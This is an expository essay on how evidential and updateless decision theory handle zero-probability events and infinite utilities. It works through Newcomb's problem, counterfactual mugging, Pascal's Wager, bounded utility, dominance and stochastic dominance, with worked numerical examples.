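# Zero-Probability Events and Infinite Utility in Updateless and Evidential Decision Theory

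## How the two theories score a choice, and where a zero can enter

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), like most decision theories, score an option by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The agent then picks the option with the highest total. EDT scores single acts, using probabilities updated on everything the agent has learned so far, while UDT scores whole plans of action, using the probabilities the agent held before it learned anything.

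The arithmetic works as long as the relevant probabilities are above zero and the values are finite. But an event can have probability zero and still be possible, and some thinkers have held that certain outcomes are infinitely good, with eternal bliss as the usual example. When an event of probability zero has infinite value, the score can be undefined in both theories, though the calculations often fail at different points.

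### Expected utility

A probability here is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is true. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella and puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take the umbrella, since 5 is more than 4.

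The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the outcomes keep the same ranking but the utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry, then leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. This is higher than 4, so the recommendation reverses. Utilities therefore have to record how much better one outcome is than another, and the standard theory uses real numbers to do this. Infinity is not a real number, and using it as a utility loses this information, because half of infinity and infinity plus a thousand are both still infinity.

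### The evidential formula

EDT averages utilities using conditional probabilities, that is, probabilities given that the agent performs the act. Let *a* be an act and let *w* range over worlds, meaning complete descriptions of how things might go, the agent's own act included. Then the score of the act is

V(a) = Σ P(w | a) U(w), summed over all worlds w,

where P(w | a) = P(w and a) / P(a).

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic form in a 1965 book, *The Logic of Decision*. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he calls V(a) the "desirability" of making it true that one does *a*. His framework puts the agent's choices and the states of the rest of nature in a single space of possibilities, so an act is an event with its own probability. This is why P(a) appears in the denominator. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes the rule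 as "Choose the action with the best news value."

If the agent has already made an observation *o*, EDT conditions on it too, so the probabilities become P(w | a and o) and the denominator becomes P(a and o).

EDT's main rival is causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only what an act would cause and ignores what the act is merely evidence for. CDT matters here mainly because some versions of UDT resemble it and others resemble EDT.

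### The updateless formula

A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. UDT scores policies by the prior, the probabilities the agent holds before any observation:

V(π) = Σ P(w if π) U(w), summed over all worlds w.

The agent finds the policy π with the highest score and then does whatever π prescribes for the observation it makes. The observation does not change the probabilities used to choose π.

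Updateless decision theory began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is another program, or one of several candidates, that calls S at some point while running. For each possible Y, S forms a probability distribution over how those world-programs would execute, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Wei Dai points out that nothing in this procedure explicitly updates on X. S can ignore world-programs that never call it with the input X and do not depend on what it would return for X, but it does not need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. Rescaling would mean dividing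 by the probability of the observation, so leaving it out matters when that probability is zero.

The 2009 version of UDT chose one output at a time. According to a comment under *UDT1.01*, Wei Dai had assumed that the best overall plan would somehow emerge from these separate choices. A revision called UDT1.1 optimised the whole policy directly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces the idea of choosing policies to earlier work outside LessWrong, by the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in 2004.

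The expression "P(w if π)" is deliberately vague, because defenders of UDT disagree about how to fill it in. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* separates two readings:

- Updateless evidential decision theory conditions on the policy, just as EDT conditions on the act. P(w if π) is then P(w and π) / P(π).
- Updateless causal decision theory uses a counterfactual, a supposition about what would happen if the agent's algorithm had a different output. In the usual formulation the counterfactual is logical: whatever depends logically on the output, such as the behaviour of an identical copy, changes along with it.

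One could also use ordinary physical causation, setting the policy by a hypothetical intervention and leaving everything earlier as it was. Soares and Fallenstein find this inadequate because a copy or a prediction made in the past would stay fixed while the policy changed. They prefer logical counterfactuals, though they concede that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of them. In a comment under *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Wei Dai calls them "potentially unnecessary" because EDT-style conditionals may be enough.

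An updateless theory can also be evidential. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026) separates the question of what an agent should suppose when it considers an option from the question of which state of information it should choose from. Conditioning answers the first and updatelessness answers the second. EDT and UDT therefore differ mainly in that an EDT agent chooses after an observation and a UDT agent chooses before it, and the argument over counterfactuals is separate from this difference.

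### Where they agree and where they part

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for such theories. A predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's predictor is 90% accurate, meaning that, given a prediction, the agent acts as predicted 90% of the time. EDT instead uses the probability of the prediction given the act. The worked example below, constructed from the Encyclopedia's payoffs, assumes that this probability is also 90% for each act and that utility equals dollars.

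- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000.
- Two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

EDT takes one box. (The two 90% figures fit together only if the agent thinks itself equally likely to do either thing. Jeffrey observes that conditional probabilities in both directions pin down the agent's probability for its own act, and he concludes that Newcomb problems may be ill posed as problems of decision.)

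The version of UDT that conditions on the policy also takes one box. The agent sees nothing informative before choosing, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, and the two sums are the same as before. For the version that uses logical counterfactuals, the result depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, her prediction changes with the agent's output, and the agent takes one box. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests that the agent might take both boxes if the predictor is only a good psychologist.

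The two theories recommend different choices in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced in his 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

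UDT scores each policy using the prior. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, so UDT pays. EDT first updates on tails. Given tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so EDT refuses. Before the toss, however, an EDT agent would favor agreeing to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* therefore classes EDT as dynamically inconsistent in this problem, because it favors paying before the toss but refusing after seeing tails.

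None of this requires a perfect predictor. In a constructed variation, Omega judges the agent's character correctly with probability r. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of −50 + 5,000r and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − r). Paying therefore has the higher expected value whenever r exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

The result depends on the prior, and on situations the agent may never meet. A reply under Nesov's post describes "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the stakes are the original ones and the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p. Refusing is the better policy when p is above about a third, even for an agent who goes on to meet Omega.

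EDT's refusal also rests on an assumption, that an agent who sees tails is sure of being in the real tails case. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that an agent who suspects it might be a simulation, run by Omega to make the prediction, has an ordinary evidential reason to pay. The post also notes that this suspicion departs somewhat from the original story, in which Omega tells the truth.

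Transparent Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with a see-through box, which the predictor fills with a million dollars only if she expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing it full. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because the choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. UDT recommends the policy of taking one box, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the box full.

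### Probability zero without impossibility

All the probabilities so far were positive, but a possible event can also have probability zero. Suppose a dart with an infinitely fine tip is thrown at a board, and its chance of hitting any region is that region's share of the board's area. A single point has no area, so the chance of hitting any given point is zero.

Giving each point a tiny positive chance instead does not help. If every point had one chance in a billion, a billion and one points would have a combined chance greater than 1, and any smaller chance would fail the same way with more points. Yet the dart does land on an exact point, and that point had probability zero beforehand. The total can still be 1 because standard probability theory adds up probabilities only over a list, which may be infinite, and the board has too many points to list.

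An event with probability zero, such as a dart landing on one exact point of an infinitely divisible board, is called a null event. Having probability zero does not by itself make an event impossible. The dart landing both on and off the same point is impossible, because that is a contradiction. Certainty can also produce null events, even when there are only finitely many possibilities. An agent that is completely sure it will not do something gives that act probability zero.

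A zero can make an expected utility ill-defined in two ways. First, it can appear in a denominator. The ratio 0/0 has no value because every number multiplied by zero gives zero, so any number would fit equally well. Second, it can multiply an infinite utility. Zero times infinity has no natural value either. For example, suppose a probability ε shrinks towards zero while the reward attached to it grows. The product then depends on how fast the reward grows. If the reward is 1/ε, the product stays at 1. If the reward is 1/ε², the product grows without limit, and if it is 1/√ε, the product shrinks to zero.

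### Four places for a zero

Which of these happens depends on what has probability zero, and on which formula the agent is using.

| What has probability zero | EDT | UDT, conditioning on the policy | UDT, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act the agent is sure not to do | 0/0 | Defined, unless the policy is null too | Defined, if the counterfactual is |
| An observation | 0/0 | No division; 0 × ∞ if the stakes there are infinite | The same |
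| A state with an infinite reward | 0 × ∞ | 0 × ∞ | 0 × ∞ |
| A policy the agent is sure not to follow | Does not arise, since EDT scores acts | 0/0 | Defined, if the counterfactual is |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the ratio definition of conditional probability holds when P(A), the probability of the condition, is not zero. This restriction matters little for most purposes, but it is awkward for EDT because a theory of choice has to score the acts an agent rejects as well as the one it performs. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Given an accurate enough description of both, every act except the one the agent will take has probability zero, so EDT has nothing to compare that act with. The same restriction appears in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, where the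 evidential agent takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb, "assuming she does not assign prior probability 0 to two-boxing".

How worrying this is depends on whether real deliberation ever gives an available act probability zero. Jeffrey describes the probability of the chosen act as rising towards 1 while the agent makes up its mind. This pushes the probabilities of the alternatives towards zero, but they need not reach it, and the ratio is well defined even at one in a trillion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that someone deciding freely should not assign probabilities to the available acts at all. If they are right, EDT's ratio lacks a denominator even when no act has probability zero.

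**Null observations.** EDT conditions on what the agent sees, so if an observation has prior probability zero, EDT's ratio is 0/0 for every act. Suppose a screen shows the exact point where the dart landed, and the agent earns one unit of utility for correctly saying whether that point is in the left or right half of the board. Every possible reading has prior probability zero, so EDT's ratio is undefined on every throw, even though the agent can see the right answer. I think this is evidence that the ratio doesn't capture everything people mean by "given".

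UDT never divides by the probability of the reading, and the policy of always answering correctly scores 1. A policy that answers correctly everywhere except at one point, q, also scores 1, because the mistake has prior weight zero. UDT therefore ranks the two policies as equal, and an agent that chose the flawed one would answer wrongly on seeing q. With finite stakes, UDT is indifferent about what to do after any single observation of probability zero. If the stakes are infinite, the calculation multiplies zero by infinity, and UDT may not even be indifferent.

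**Null states with infinite rewards.** A state with probability zero can carry an infinite reward even when the agent's act is ordinary and there is nothing to observe. In a constructed example, an agent chooses between 10 units of utility for certain and a ticket that pays an infinite reward if a dart hits the exact centre of a board, and nothing otherwise. Hitting the exact centre has probability zero, but buying the ticket has positive probability, so EDT can condition on the purchase and scores the ticket as 0 × ∞ + 1 × 0. UDT gives the same expression, because a policy is just an act when there is nothing to observe. Both theories therefore rank the ticket the same way whatever value one gives 0 × ∞, so a case like this cannot by itself distinguish them.

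**Null policies.** A version of UDT that conditions on the policy can divide by zero, as EDT can when it conditions on an act. An agent certain that it will follow one policy gives every other policy probability zero, so it cannot score them. Even an agent with no idea what it will do can have this problem if there are infinitely many possible observations. If it expects to choose between two acts by flipping a fair coin for each observation, ten possible observations give 1,024 policies, each with probability 1/1,024. With infinitely many observations, each policy has probability zero.

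An act can be null even when the policy that prescribes it is not. Suppose a perfect predictor never shows a full box to anyone who would take both boxes. Then "the box is full and the agent takes both" is a null event, but the agent may still give a positive probability to having the policy that would take both.

Other formulations of UDT avoid the ratio. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* presents a decision problem as a tree in which some branches depend on chance and others on the player's strategy. Fixing a strategy gives a distribution over the branches directly, without using the probability that the player adopts it. Wei Dai's original formula also uses one distribution per output and does not require it to come from a ratio. Both formulations therefore need another source for the distribution. In a simple game, the rules provide it. But when a deterministic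 program considers an output it will never return, supposing that it returns that output may be a contradiction, which is a worse problem than a zero-probability event. Working out what follows from that supposition would require a theory of logical counterfactuals.

Where the zero enters also limits what a better account of conditional probability could fix. Suppose such an account gave EDT a value for P(w | a and o) after a null observation. That value could be as high as 1, and in that case an infinite reward in w would count in full, even though the agent's prior gave the whole situation probability zero. UDT would still weight the reward by the prior, and so give it zero weight.

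## Giving zero-probability events no weight, or ruling out infinite utility

The most conservative repairs keep both formulas and address only the product 0 × ∞. The zero convention sets this product to zero, so a zero-probability event adds nothing to expected utility, however large its payoff. Bounded utility sets finite limits on how good or bad an outcome can be, so no payoff is infinite.

### The case for the zero convention

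The convention comes from measure theory, the branch of mathematics behind modern probability, and it extends the result for finite prizes to infinite ones. Suppose the constructed dart ticket had a prize of 1,000 units instead of an infinite reward. Its expected utility would be 0 × 1,000, which is zero, and it would still be zero if the prize were a million or a trillion. If an infinite prize is the limit of these growing prizes, the natural value for its expectation is the limit of theirs, which is also zero. A shrinking probability times a growing reward can approach any value, but only because the probability is positive at every step, whereas the dart's chance of hitting the centre is exactly zero from the start.

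Stochasticism, as Russell calls it in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, is the widely accepted idea that two prospects are equally good if they have the same probability distribution over outcomes. It also supports giving the null prize no weight. The dart ticket and a blank piece of paper both yield nothing with probability 1, so by Stochasticism the ticket is worth no more than the paper. Anyone who gives the null prize some weight has to explain what makes a gamble good besides its outcomes and their probabilities.

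### Pascal's Wager

The difference between a probability of zero and a very small one can matter a great deal. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should "wager for God", or roughly, take up a religious life, because the possible reward is infinite. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* presents the argument as a table, where p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite.

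| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is positive, wagering for God has a score of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞, and wagering against God has a finite score. This holds whether p is a half or one in a trillion. If p is zero, the convention reduces the scores to f₁ and f₃, and the choice depends only on which life is better in a world without God.

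Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person may set p to zero. Many accept a requirement called regularity, which allows probability zero only for impossibilities. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) cites Shimony's betting argument for regularity, which is that an agent who violates it will accept a set of bets that can lose money and cannot make any. For example, an agent who gives the dart no chance of hitting the centre should see nothing wrong with promising, for nothing in return, to pay $100 if it does.

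Regularity is hard to satisfy, though, even outside idealised examples like the dart. Hájek and Jackson point out that a radium atom's chance of decaying at exactly noon is also zero. Infinitesimal probabilities might avoid the zero, but they raise other problems. According to *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, regular probabilities can change when a set of outcomes is moved rigidly from one place to another, so physical laws that treat all places alike could not determine them. Easwaran argues in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* that the popular case for infinitesimal credences rests on two mistakes.

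So zero is a legitimate probability for some possible events, but it is less clear that God's existence is one of them. The board's geometry gives its centre probability zero, but nothing as definite sets p to zero. Hájek and Jackson allow that someone could assign zero without being completely certain that God does not exist, but say this may still be dogmatic.

### When every act scores infinity

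The convention has no effect on infinite rewards with positive probability, which cause a different problem. Hájek grants all of Pascal's premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice between two acts to chance, can also have infinite expected utility. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility is ½ × ∞ plus half of a finite value, which is still ∞. The same is true of wagering only if a die lands six, or only if a lottery ticket wins.

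Hájek then extends the point to acts with no religious purpose. Someone who ignores the Wager and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up wagering for God, and any positive chance of that makes the expected utility of going for a beer infinite. Every act then has the same maximal expected utility, and "all practical reasoning turns out to be useless". Hájek takes this to refute either decision theory or the naive use of infinite utilities within it.

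Giving zero-probability events no weight therefore keeps infinite rewards from affecting an agent's decision only if every such reward has probability zero whatever the agent does. If every available act leaves even a one-in-a-googol chance of an infinite reward, the acts all have infinite expected utility and tie.

Expected utility alone gives no reason to prefer a 90% chance of an infinite reward to a 10% chance, so one could add a tie-breaker. Schlesinger proposed choosing the act with the highest probability of the prize, which ranks outright wagering above the coin toss. Hájek finds the principle plausible at first sight but points out that Pascal never used it.

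### Bounded utility

If utility is bounded, every utility lies between −M and M for some finite number M. A null event then contributes zero times a finite number, which is zero, so no convention for multiplying zero by infinity is needed. Hájek's ties also disappear, because halving the chance of a finite reward halves its contribution to the score.

The main argument for excluding infinite utility comes from the axioms behind expected utility theory. One of them, Continuity, says that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse, where each gives X a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Let X be salvation, with infinite utility, Y one dollar and Z nothing. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that controls the chance of salvation. The agent prefers the gamble to the dollar at every positive setting and switches to the dollar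 only at zero. No gamble with a positive chance of salvation is worse than the dollar, so Continuity fails.

Whether Continuity also requires a bound on utility depends on which gambles the agent can face. Hájek and Jackson note that the axiom is compatible with finite utilities that have no upper limit, while Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, holds that the standard axioms imply a bound. These claims are consistent if Kosonen's allows gambles with infinitely many outcomes. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite although every prize is finite. For someone who values money linearly, this game can replace salvation in the argument about the dial.

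Bounding utility does not automatically defeat Pascal's wager. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal's audience is finite, so there is a smallest positive probability that any member assigns to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would persuade them all. The bound has to be fairly low to block the argument. In Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day, and the victim thinks the chance of a genuine offer is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 days. An agent with bounded utility keeps the wallet only if it values the whole reward at less than 10 quadrillion times the value of a single day.

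Bounding utility creates a problem when utility measures the welfare of many people. Kosonen combines bounded utility with total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, and shows that the result can favour a prospect that is worse for everyone affected. In one example, a risky prospect gives Alice and Bob an even chance of both having welfare 1 or both having 0. A safe prospect gives 1 to exactly one of them, with equal chances. Each person has a half chance of 1 either way. But bounded utility must flatten out somewhere as total welfare rises, and where it does, the second unit of welfare adds less utility than the first, so the safe prospect has higher expected utility. We can extend Kosonen's example by giving the risky prospect slightly better odds. It is then better for both Alice and Bob but can still rank below the safe one. This objection doesn't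 apply to an agent that cares only about its own welfare.

### Unbounded utility and infinite utility

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue against unbounded finite utilities, but their argument does not rule out infinite ones. They imagine Lin, who values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg game plus $100. The trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. On arriving, Lin learns that the other ticket has won $16. The swap would now bring in $116, but Lin values the unplayed ticket above any finite sum, so Lin keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

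Any other result would have had the same effect, since every possible prize is finite. Lin therefore ends up with something certain to be worse than staying at home. Russell and Isaacs attribute this to a violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any finite or countably infinite list of mutually exclusive events that covers every possibility, where each event has positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, and better given some, then it is better overall. Lin's preferences violate this principle because Lin prefers the original ticket given any result of the other game, but prefers the other ticket given any result of the original game.

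An agent can value something infinitely and still satisfy this principle. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, compared with staying home. She ranks prospects by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. The principle rules out an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, and Maggie's preferences contain no such sequence. Bounded utilities are therefore sufficient but not necessary to avoid Lin's problem.

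Maggie's ranking also fits the zero convention better than the symbol ∞ does. In a constructed application to the Wager, salvation replaces the aquarium. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager gives a lower chance of salvation than wagering outright, so it ranks lower, which removes Hájek's tie. If no option has a positive chance of salvation, only the finite goods matter. The ranking still violates Continuity and lets even the smallest increase in the chance of salvation outweigh any finite good.

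### The dominance objection

Under both conservative answers, a state with probability zero cannot affect the score. In the constructed example below, the agent's choice has no bearing on where the dart lands.

| | Dart hits the exact centre (probability 0) | Dart lands elsewhere (probability 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 5 |
| Act B | 5 | 5 |

Both acts score 5. But A cannot turn out worse than B and could turn out better, so it seems a sensible agent should choose A. Bounding utility does not help, because every payoff here is already finite. If the 100 were replaced with ∞, both acts would still score 5 under the zero convention.

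Kosonen develops the objection from a case in a 2014 article by Hájek. Someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times. If every toss lands heads, one prospect sends the agent to heaven and the other sends the agent to hell. Otherwise, nothing happens. The all-heads outcome has probability zero, so the two prospects have the same expected utility. Hájek replies that an agent need not be indifferent between prospects with equal expected utility, and that dominance can settle the choice.

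Kosonen shows that this reply violates Continuity. Suppose prospect A pays $10 if every toss lands heads, B pays $1 if every toss lands heads, and C loses $10 for certain. With dominance as a tie-breaker, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity then requires that some gamble between A and C be better than B. But a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected value of −10(1 − p), which is negative for every p less than 1. B has an expected value of zero, so no such gamble exists.

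Defenders who exclude infinite utility because of Continuity cannot use the tie-breaker without giving up that reason. Kosonen's argument is not a new problem for defenders who accept infinite utility and rely on the zero convention, since they have already abandoned Continuity. But to use the tie-breaker, they would have to give up Stochasticism, because A and B both yield 5 with probability 1.

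*Standard Decision Theory Corrected* (Vallentyne 2000) changes the method of evaluation instead. Its main example is a lottery that picks a positive whole number, with every number equally probable. Each number must have probability zero, as with the points on the dartboard, so holding ticket 3 has the same expected utility as holding ticket 3 and a million others. Vallentyne regards this result as plainly wrong.

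The proposed replacement, Superset Betterness, first compares options as if only finitely many numbers could win. If the prize is worth one unit and the draw is limited to n numbers, including 1, 2 and 3, then holding tickets 1 and 2 is worth 2/n and holding ticket 3 is worth 1/n. The two tickets remain better by 1/n however many numbers are added, so the rule ranks them higher in the infinite lottery too. In general, the rule requires a fixed positive k and a finite starting set such that, in every finite set of size n containing the starting set, the better option's expected value is higher by at least k/n. This minimum excludes cases where the advantage shrinks so fast that the options are equal in the limit. Vallentyne keeps the strict preferences that expected utility gives and reconsiders only the ties.

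Vallentyne assumes a finite prize, and the rule can give the opposite ranking if the prize is infinite. In a hypothetical choice, the agent can have 10 units for certain or a ticket that pays if number 3 is drawn. If the ticket pays 1,000 units, it is worth 1,000/n in a draw from n numbers. This falls below 10 once n passes 100, so the rule favours the certain 10. If the ticket pays an infinite reward, it is worth ∞ in every finite draw that includes number 3, so the rule favours the ticket. A zero-probability chance of an infinite reward would then outweigh any finite good, which the zero convention is meant to prevent.

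One can also object to the lottery itself. The whole numbers can be put in a list, and a list of zeros adds up to zero, so a fair lottery on them violates countable additivity, the standard rule for adding probabilities over infinite lists. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, notes that dominance reasoning is unavailable if an agent's probabilities are nonconglomerable, meaning roughly that an event's overall probability can fall outside the range of its probabilities given each of several exhaustive alternatives. Failures of countable additivity lead to this defect. The objection doesn't apply to the dart example, because the points on a board can't be put in a list.

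### Stochastic dominance as a supplement

Stochastic dominance compares two options by their chances of reaching each level of payoff, whereas ordinary dominance compares them state by state. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff, it is at least as likely to yield that much or more, and for some payoff it is more likely to. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates this with a coin toss where one ticket pays $1 on heads and another pays $2 on tails. Neither ticket is better in every state, but the second stochastically dominates the first because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2.

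Stochastic dominance can rank options whose expected utilities are both infinite. In one of Tarsney's cases, one option gives a 1% chance of an infinite reward and another gives a 10% chance, with 10 units otherwise. It favours the second. It can also rank some options that mix infinite rewards with infinite punishments, whose expected utility is undefined.

Tarsney wants to replace expected utility with this rule and permit any option that no other option stochastically dominates. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls that "absurd" and recommends the rule only as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Sempere's narrower proposal has a clear advantage, because stochastic dominance alone rules out very few options. Tarsney acknowledges that it does not require preferring a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10, but argues that it rules out many more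 options once an agent accounts for its uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains.

Even as a backup, stochastic dominance only partly answers Hájek. In a constructed version of the Wager, suppose God exists with probability 0.01, a religious life is worth 9 units if God does not exist, and an irreligious life is worth 10 in either case. Wagering outright gives a 1% chance of salvation, and tossing a coin to decide gives 0.5%. But the coin toss gives a 50.5% chance of at least 10 units, against 1% for wagering outright, so neither option stochastically dominates the other.

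The rule also fails to answer the dominance objection, since a payoff in a null state doesn't change the probability of reaching any level. The usual definition can miss even a difference that is certain, as Russell shows. In Russell's example, Heaven and Hell each have uncountably many circles, and probability is spread so thinly that a person sure to reach Heaven has zero probability of reaching any given circle of it or a better one. The same is true of a person sure to go to Hell, and both are certain to do at least as well as any given circle of Hell, so the definition treats their prospects as equal. Russell fixes the definition by comparing the probabilities of whole sets of outcomes, such as "somewhere in Heaven". An agent can safely ignore one null event, or countably many, but an uncountable collection of them may carry all the probability.

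### Applying the answers to EDT and UDT

EDT and UDT still agree about the dart ticket. Under the zero convention, both give it a score of zero and prefer a guaranteed 10 units. Bounding utility has the same effect.

UDT and EDT differ when the null event is an observation, such as the screen's report of where the dart landed. Under either conservative answer, UDT still ties the always-correct policy with the one that errs only at q, even if the stakes at q are high. The always-correct policy dominates the other, so adding dominance as a tie-breaker gives UDT a reason to answer correctly at q. EDT has no scores to tie, so the tie-breaker can't help it.

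The choice of tie-breaker matters in problems with predictors. In one constructed version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds either an infinite reward or nothing, and the prediction is correct with probability 0.9 whichever act the agent chooses. EDT scores taking one box at 0.9 × ∞ and taking both at 0.1 × ∞ plus a finite amount. Both scores are infinite, so EDT no longer favours taking one box, and neither does the version of UDT that conditions on the policy. Dominance would then favour taking both boxes, which is no worse if the closed box is full and better if it is empty, but this is the causal reasoning that EDT normally rejects. Schlesinger's principle, applied to the conditional probabilities, favours taking one box. Bounding utility also avoids the problem, since EDT takes one box as usual when the reward is finite and large enough. If the predictor is certain to be right,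 the zero convention is enough by itself, because taking both boxes scores 0 × ∞ + 1,000 = 1,000 and taking one scores ∞.

Neither answer gives a value to a null act, because EDT would have to divide by zero to get the conditional probabilities before multiplying them by utilities. If utility is bounded, any way of filling in the missing probabilities would put the act's score between −M and M, but the bound doesn't determine where in that range. Hájek and Jackson remark, about a different undefined expectation, that an inequality fails when one side is undefined. By the same reasoning, EDT cannot rank the act an agent intends above one it is certain to reject. The same holds for null policies when UDT conditions on the policy.

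## Assuming that every act keeps a small probability

If EDT can't score an act with probability zero, a natural remedy is to assume that every available act has a small positive probability. This is realistic, since people press wrong buttons and machines malfunction, and it keeps the ratio well defined. But the ratio then measures what follows when the act happens by accident, which may be very different from what would follow if the agent chose it. With infinite utilities, the score can also depend on how quickly the various small probabilities shrink.

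### The act a rational agent would never choose

In *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) describes a coin toss that will pay an agent $5 on heads and $1 on tails. The agent can leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has a probability of ¾. Leaving it fair is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = $3, and loading it is worth ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = $2, so a perfectly rational agent leaves it fair.

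But if the agent knows that it is perfectly rational, it assigns probability zero to loading the coin. It calculated the $2 from probabilities conditional on loading, which are now 0/0 and so undefined. Without the $2, the agent has no reason to reject loading, so loading becomes possible again. The agent can then calculate the $2 again, and it rejects loading.

Martin Cooke replies in a comment on the post that the problem's description fixes the two probabilities at ¼ and ¾, and that the agent shouldn't feed the result of its deliberation back into the calculation. This is sensible, but it requires the agent to get its conditional probabilities from something other than the ratio EDT uses.

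Pruss doubts that changing the formalism would be enough, because a perfectly rational agent that cannot act irrationally would still have to suppose something impossible. Imagine that the agent also gets one cent for being perfectly rational by nature. It can count on the cent whatever it does, so loading the coin is worth $2.01. But anyone who loads the coin is not perfectly rational and gets no cent, so loading is worth $2.00.

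One reply is that nobody is perfectly rational, so even a much worse act keeps a positive probability. *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (Pruss 2026) gives this reply, on the grounds that we always have a chance of "screwing up". Pruss is not entirely satisfied with it, because someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture may have no chance at all of choosing the torture, and it would be odd if this made the choice impossible to justify. Pruss leaves open whether this is a good objection. A defender could say that there is still some chance of choosing the torture by mistake, for example by misreading a form.

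The other doubt concerns Good's theorem, which says that, under certain independence conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a rational choice. In a constructed example, an agent can take 4 units for certain or a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Without further information, the bet is worth 5. If the agent can look at the coin first, it takes the bet on heads and the 4 units on tails, which averages 7. An agent that looked and then mixed up the two options would average only 2, so the theorem does not hold for agents that make mistakes. It is usually interpreted as applying to a perfectly rational agent that chooses by expected utility, and the acts such an agent rejects have probability zero. Pruss suggests that the theorem could be restated as a limit for agents that become more and more nearly perfect, but he would rather not have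 to do this.

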